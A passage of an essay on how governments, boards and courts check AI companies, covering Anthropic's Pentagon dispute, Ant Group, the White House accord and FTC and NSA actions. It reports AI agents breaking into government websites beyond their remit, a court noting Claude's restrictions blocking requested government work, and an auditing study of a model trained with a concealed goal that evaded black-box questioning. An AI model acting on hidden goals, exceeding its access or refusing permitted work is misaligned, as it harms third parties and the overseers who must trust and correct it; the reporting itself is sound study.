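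Anthropic has a good reason for accepting that second gap. An AI system that fought its developers whenever it decided they had lost legitimacy would be dangerous if its judgement was wrong or its values were flawed. A model can't fully guard against both a corrupt company and the model's own mistakes, so protection against a corrupt company has to come largely from people who can see what the company is training and stop it.

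### Who can change and check the rules

Each company writes its own rules and can change them without outside approval. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation could object only through the directors they appoint. Publishing the rules helps a little, because journalists and staff can see when a company drops a promise.

Outsiders can test whether a public model follows the published rules by asking it to help with a power grab, but a model with a well-hidden loyalty would pass. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

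The experiment was small and its hidden goal fairly crude, so real detection could be harder. The result gives a strong reason to care about what auditors are allowed to examine. Several leading companies have promised to hire outside auditors under a September 2026 accord with the White House, but auditors who can only chat with a model may do no better than the fourth team.

### Presidents, prime ministers and autocrats

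These few cases show, for example, that a board with the legal right to dismiss its chief executive can't always do it. They can't show how often such checks fail, because people hear about it when a board loses a public fight but seldom when a director quietly talks an executive out of something. The cases also come from just three organisations and from a time when companies still needed their staff, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether executives or politicians are harder to restrain.

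Voters can remove an elected head of government, courts can overrule one, and many constitutions limit how long one can serve. Zuckerberg and Musk have no term limits and can't lose a vote at their own companies, though outside those companies they have much less power than a president. Removing a political leader between elections is often difficult too. Congress has never removed a US president through impeachment, though prime ministers are easier to replace. Staff can be a powerful check on a leader, but only if they have stopped supporting that leader. In July 2022, more than 50 ministers and aides resigned within about two days, which forced Boris Johnson to announce his own resignation. OpenAI's staff still supported Altman, and their threat to resign en masse brought him back.

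Autocrats face few formal limits, but they are in constant danger from their colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them. A founder who holds most of the shareholder votes is safer from the people around him. If Meta's managers locked Zuckerberg out of the building, a court would order them to let him back in, and the police would enforce the order. But the police could also arrest him on a court's order, which few autocrats have to fear while they are in office.

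## Disputes between AI companies and governments

A government with police and courts should win any open fight with a company at home, and in China it has. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped Jack Ma's company from selling shares ten days after he criticised them in a speech. The US government has had a harder time. It spent much of 2026 trying to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of Claude, but by early December Anthropic had kept both. In most of its other dealings with AI companies that year, it asked for cooperation instead of ordering it.

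### Ant Group and Jack Ma

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, and by 2020 it also arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. Jack Ma, a co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, controlled Ant and wanted to list it in Shanghai and Hong Kong to raise at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators wanted Ant to follow rules more like those for banks. This was reasonable because Ant kept only about 2% of the loans on its own books, so its partner banks and investors would have taken most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying.

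On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Ant Group, told an audience in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On 2 November the regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would make online lenders put up at least 30% of the money for joint loans. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

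Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. In January 2023 Ant announced changes that cut Ma's share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%. That July Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. Ma accepted all of this and never challenged the government in court.

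The government won, but its crackdown also hurt its own interests by spreading to other technology companies and wiping more than a trillion dollars off their market value. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with other business leaders, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. By then Xi wanted private companies to help China compete with the United States.

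Despite the friendlier tone, the Chinese government still restricts people who know how to build AI. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. According to the *Financial Times*, China then stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 its planning agency prohibited the sale.

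A Chinese executive who tried to use AI against the Communist Party would have to hide the attempt extremely well. But the government can't order people to have good ideas, and each exit ban gives founders another reason to start their companies abroad.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly what the Pentagon did with Claude.

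In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal weapons and surveillance, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

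At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower and covered only national security systems. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had just called Anthropic a hostile company in a memo, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here".

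Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| Law the Pentagon used | Who ruled | Ruling | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military procurement provision from 2010 | Judge Lin in California, 27 August | Designation unlawful | A possible appeal by the government |
| The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

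Lin had already temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders in March. In August she found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising them. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so their remaining argument was that they did not trust the company. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI suppliers.

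The appeals judges in Washington were more deferential to the government. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war when the harm on the other side was one company's financial loss. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted in September that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority decided that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

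On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

Michael's memo also warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. This is essentially the fear of a secret loyalty, and it isn't foolish, but every supplier poses the same danger, including those that replaced Anthropic.

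The Pentagon quickly replaced Anthropic. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had left the company (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest would soon follow, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic kept its two limits and lost most of its military work. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the Pentagon turned to companies that hadn't insisted on such limits.

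Anthropic could have suffered much more. It told Lin that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By then the government's lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's total ban, telling her that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the dispute didn't test how far that law reaches.

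### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

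Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Even so, a private company had a capability that many intelligence agencies would want, and no law specified who should get access.

The government now needed something from a company it had labelled a security risk. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and helps protect government systems, had begun using the model. She found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear that Anthropic might sabotage its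 own software.

Officials also had some influence over who else got it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give it to about 70 more organisations. Some officials reportedly worried that Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power left to serve the government.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the general public. For the nine weeks before that, Anthropic alone had decided who could use such a model. The restriction was probably wise, since an immediate release would have helped criminals as much as defenders. But a hospital or foreign government that Anthropic left out had no right of appeal.

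### The White House accord

OpenAI's AI agents caused several embarrassing incidents in the summer of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an AI safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its commitments are voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House wanted to reassure the public without slowing the industry, and the companies presumably preferred promises to a law.

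Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises. The reports go to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board. Zuckerberg decides who sits on Meta's board.

There are good reasons to doubt that companies will report on themselves. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that OpenAI didn't notice until outside researchers found out. In June another of its agents broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

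The White House has since added deadlines. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has agreed what they should check. Still, the deadlines make it easier for the public to see whether a company has kept its promises.

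Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Until it does, a company could leave without breaking the law. Leaving might still be risky, since every company that signed had seen how Trump treated Anthropic in February. The accord isn't entirely voluntary, because the president can cut off a company's federal business. He could use that power just as easily to get a company to help him as to make its AI safer.

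### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can demand information from AI companies without their consent. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

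The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general power to decide how safe AI must be. It enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has often punished companies for breaking their own privacy promises. It could treat safety promises the same way. If a company falsely told customers that outside auditors checked its models, the FTC might call that deception, even if the company had promised the audits under an accord that has no penalties.

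The investigation has not yet produced a public finding against either company. Its independence is open to question because Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. No public evidence shows that he ordered the investigation, but a company that had quarrelled with him would have reason to wonder whether he did.

### The NSA's request

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Only a small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. The NSA may have known about some, but it was evidently worried about what the companies would find next.

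On 5 December the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. So the NSA got more secrecy but no public promise to stop. The companies may have agreed to more in private.

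The US government's legal powers over AI companies have gaps. Its power to keep patent applications secret doesn't help if a company never applies for a patent. The NSA had a similar problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began working on cryptography, a field it had previously had almost to itself. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after he protested. The NSA later persuaded some researchers to send it their papers before publication.

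A pause by two companies might not achieve much. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She wants companies to disclose the discoveries carefully but not to slow the research.

### How much governments depend on the companies

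*AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, an agency story in the Free Press Journal in July 2026, summarises an article by Emanuele Rossi for the Politeia Research Foundation. Rossi argues that Western states still have political authority, regulatory power and armies, but depend on private companies for AI technology that governments often neither develop nor own. At the G7 summit in France in June, Sam Altman held one-to-one meetings with heads of government under the kind of protocol normally used for states.

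Rossi thinks US allies have an extra problem because they need American companies' AI for their security, but the US government can cut off access whenever it decides its interests require this. A European government might therefore depend on both an American company and the American president.

He also doubts that the West's lead will last long enough to be useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of about two months. Armies may need longer than that to put a new model to use, so the lead could be gone before they benefit from it.

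An executive who meets a prime minister can try to persuade them but cannot make the decision. Still, the Pentagon's experience with Claude supports Rossi's main point while showing its limits. The Pentagon depended on the AI industry, but it could replace a single supplier in about six months because competitors' models were nearly as good.

### Which side prevailed

These disputes fit two accounts of who has more power. The first is that governments do. Ma lost control of his company after one speech. Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off in an afternoon, and seven months later Amodei was at the White House with other executives for the signing of the accord. No company in these cases defied a court or a law. Even Anthropic's victory in California depended on one branch of government, the courts, restraining another.

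On the other account, the US government can compel the companies but seldom does, because it needs what they make. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and sought access to Mythos within weeks. The accord and the reported cryptography request both rely on the companies' cooperation, and in both cases the companies knew more about the danger than officials did.

The first account better explains what happened to individual companies, and the second better explains what happened to the industry. A government with several suppliers can punish one of them and still use the others. Punishing all of them, or the only important one, would be much harder. China avoids some of this difficulty by keeping every founder within reach of the authorities, though its government also became friendlier to private companies when it needed them to compete.

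None of these disputes took place during a takeoff. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, and at the illustrative tenfold pace, AI capability would double almost 17 times in that period. The contest would be over before Anthropic's lawsuit was. No company had AI that could defeat an army or run a country, so the disputes didn't test whether soldiers and judges could still stop a company that did.

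The public record also has large gaps. Accounts of why Xi stopped Ant's share sale rely on unnamed sources, and much of what the Pentagon and the NSA do with AI is classified. The public also seldom hears about disputes in which one side quietly gives way.

| Dispute | What the company wanted | What the government wanted | Means | Who gave way | Unsettled by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
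| Ant Group, from 2020 | To list its shares and avoid bank-like rules | Control over its lending | Suspended listing, new rules, fines | Ma | How much freedom Chinese founders now have |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | To keep two limits on military use | "All lawful uses" | Blacklisting by the government, lawsuits by Anthropic | Neither on the two limits | Whether the full appeals court will rehear the case |
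| Mythos Preview | To choose who got the model first | Access for itself and a say over others | Anthropic's control of the model, talks with officials | Mostly the government | Who should decide next time |
| White House accord | To avoid binding rules | Public reassurance without slowing the industry | Voluntary promises, later deadlines | Both, a little | Whether companies comply and whether it becomes law |
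| FTC investigation | To limit costs and forced changes to its models | Documents and testimony | Subpoenas | Not yet clear | Whether the FTC will bring a case |
| NSA request | To continue research with safeguards | A pause and closer coordination | A reported request, a public reply | The companies, in part | Whether they agreed to more in private |
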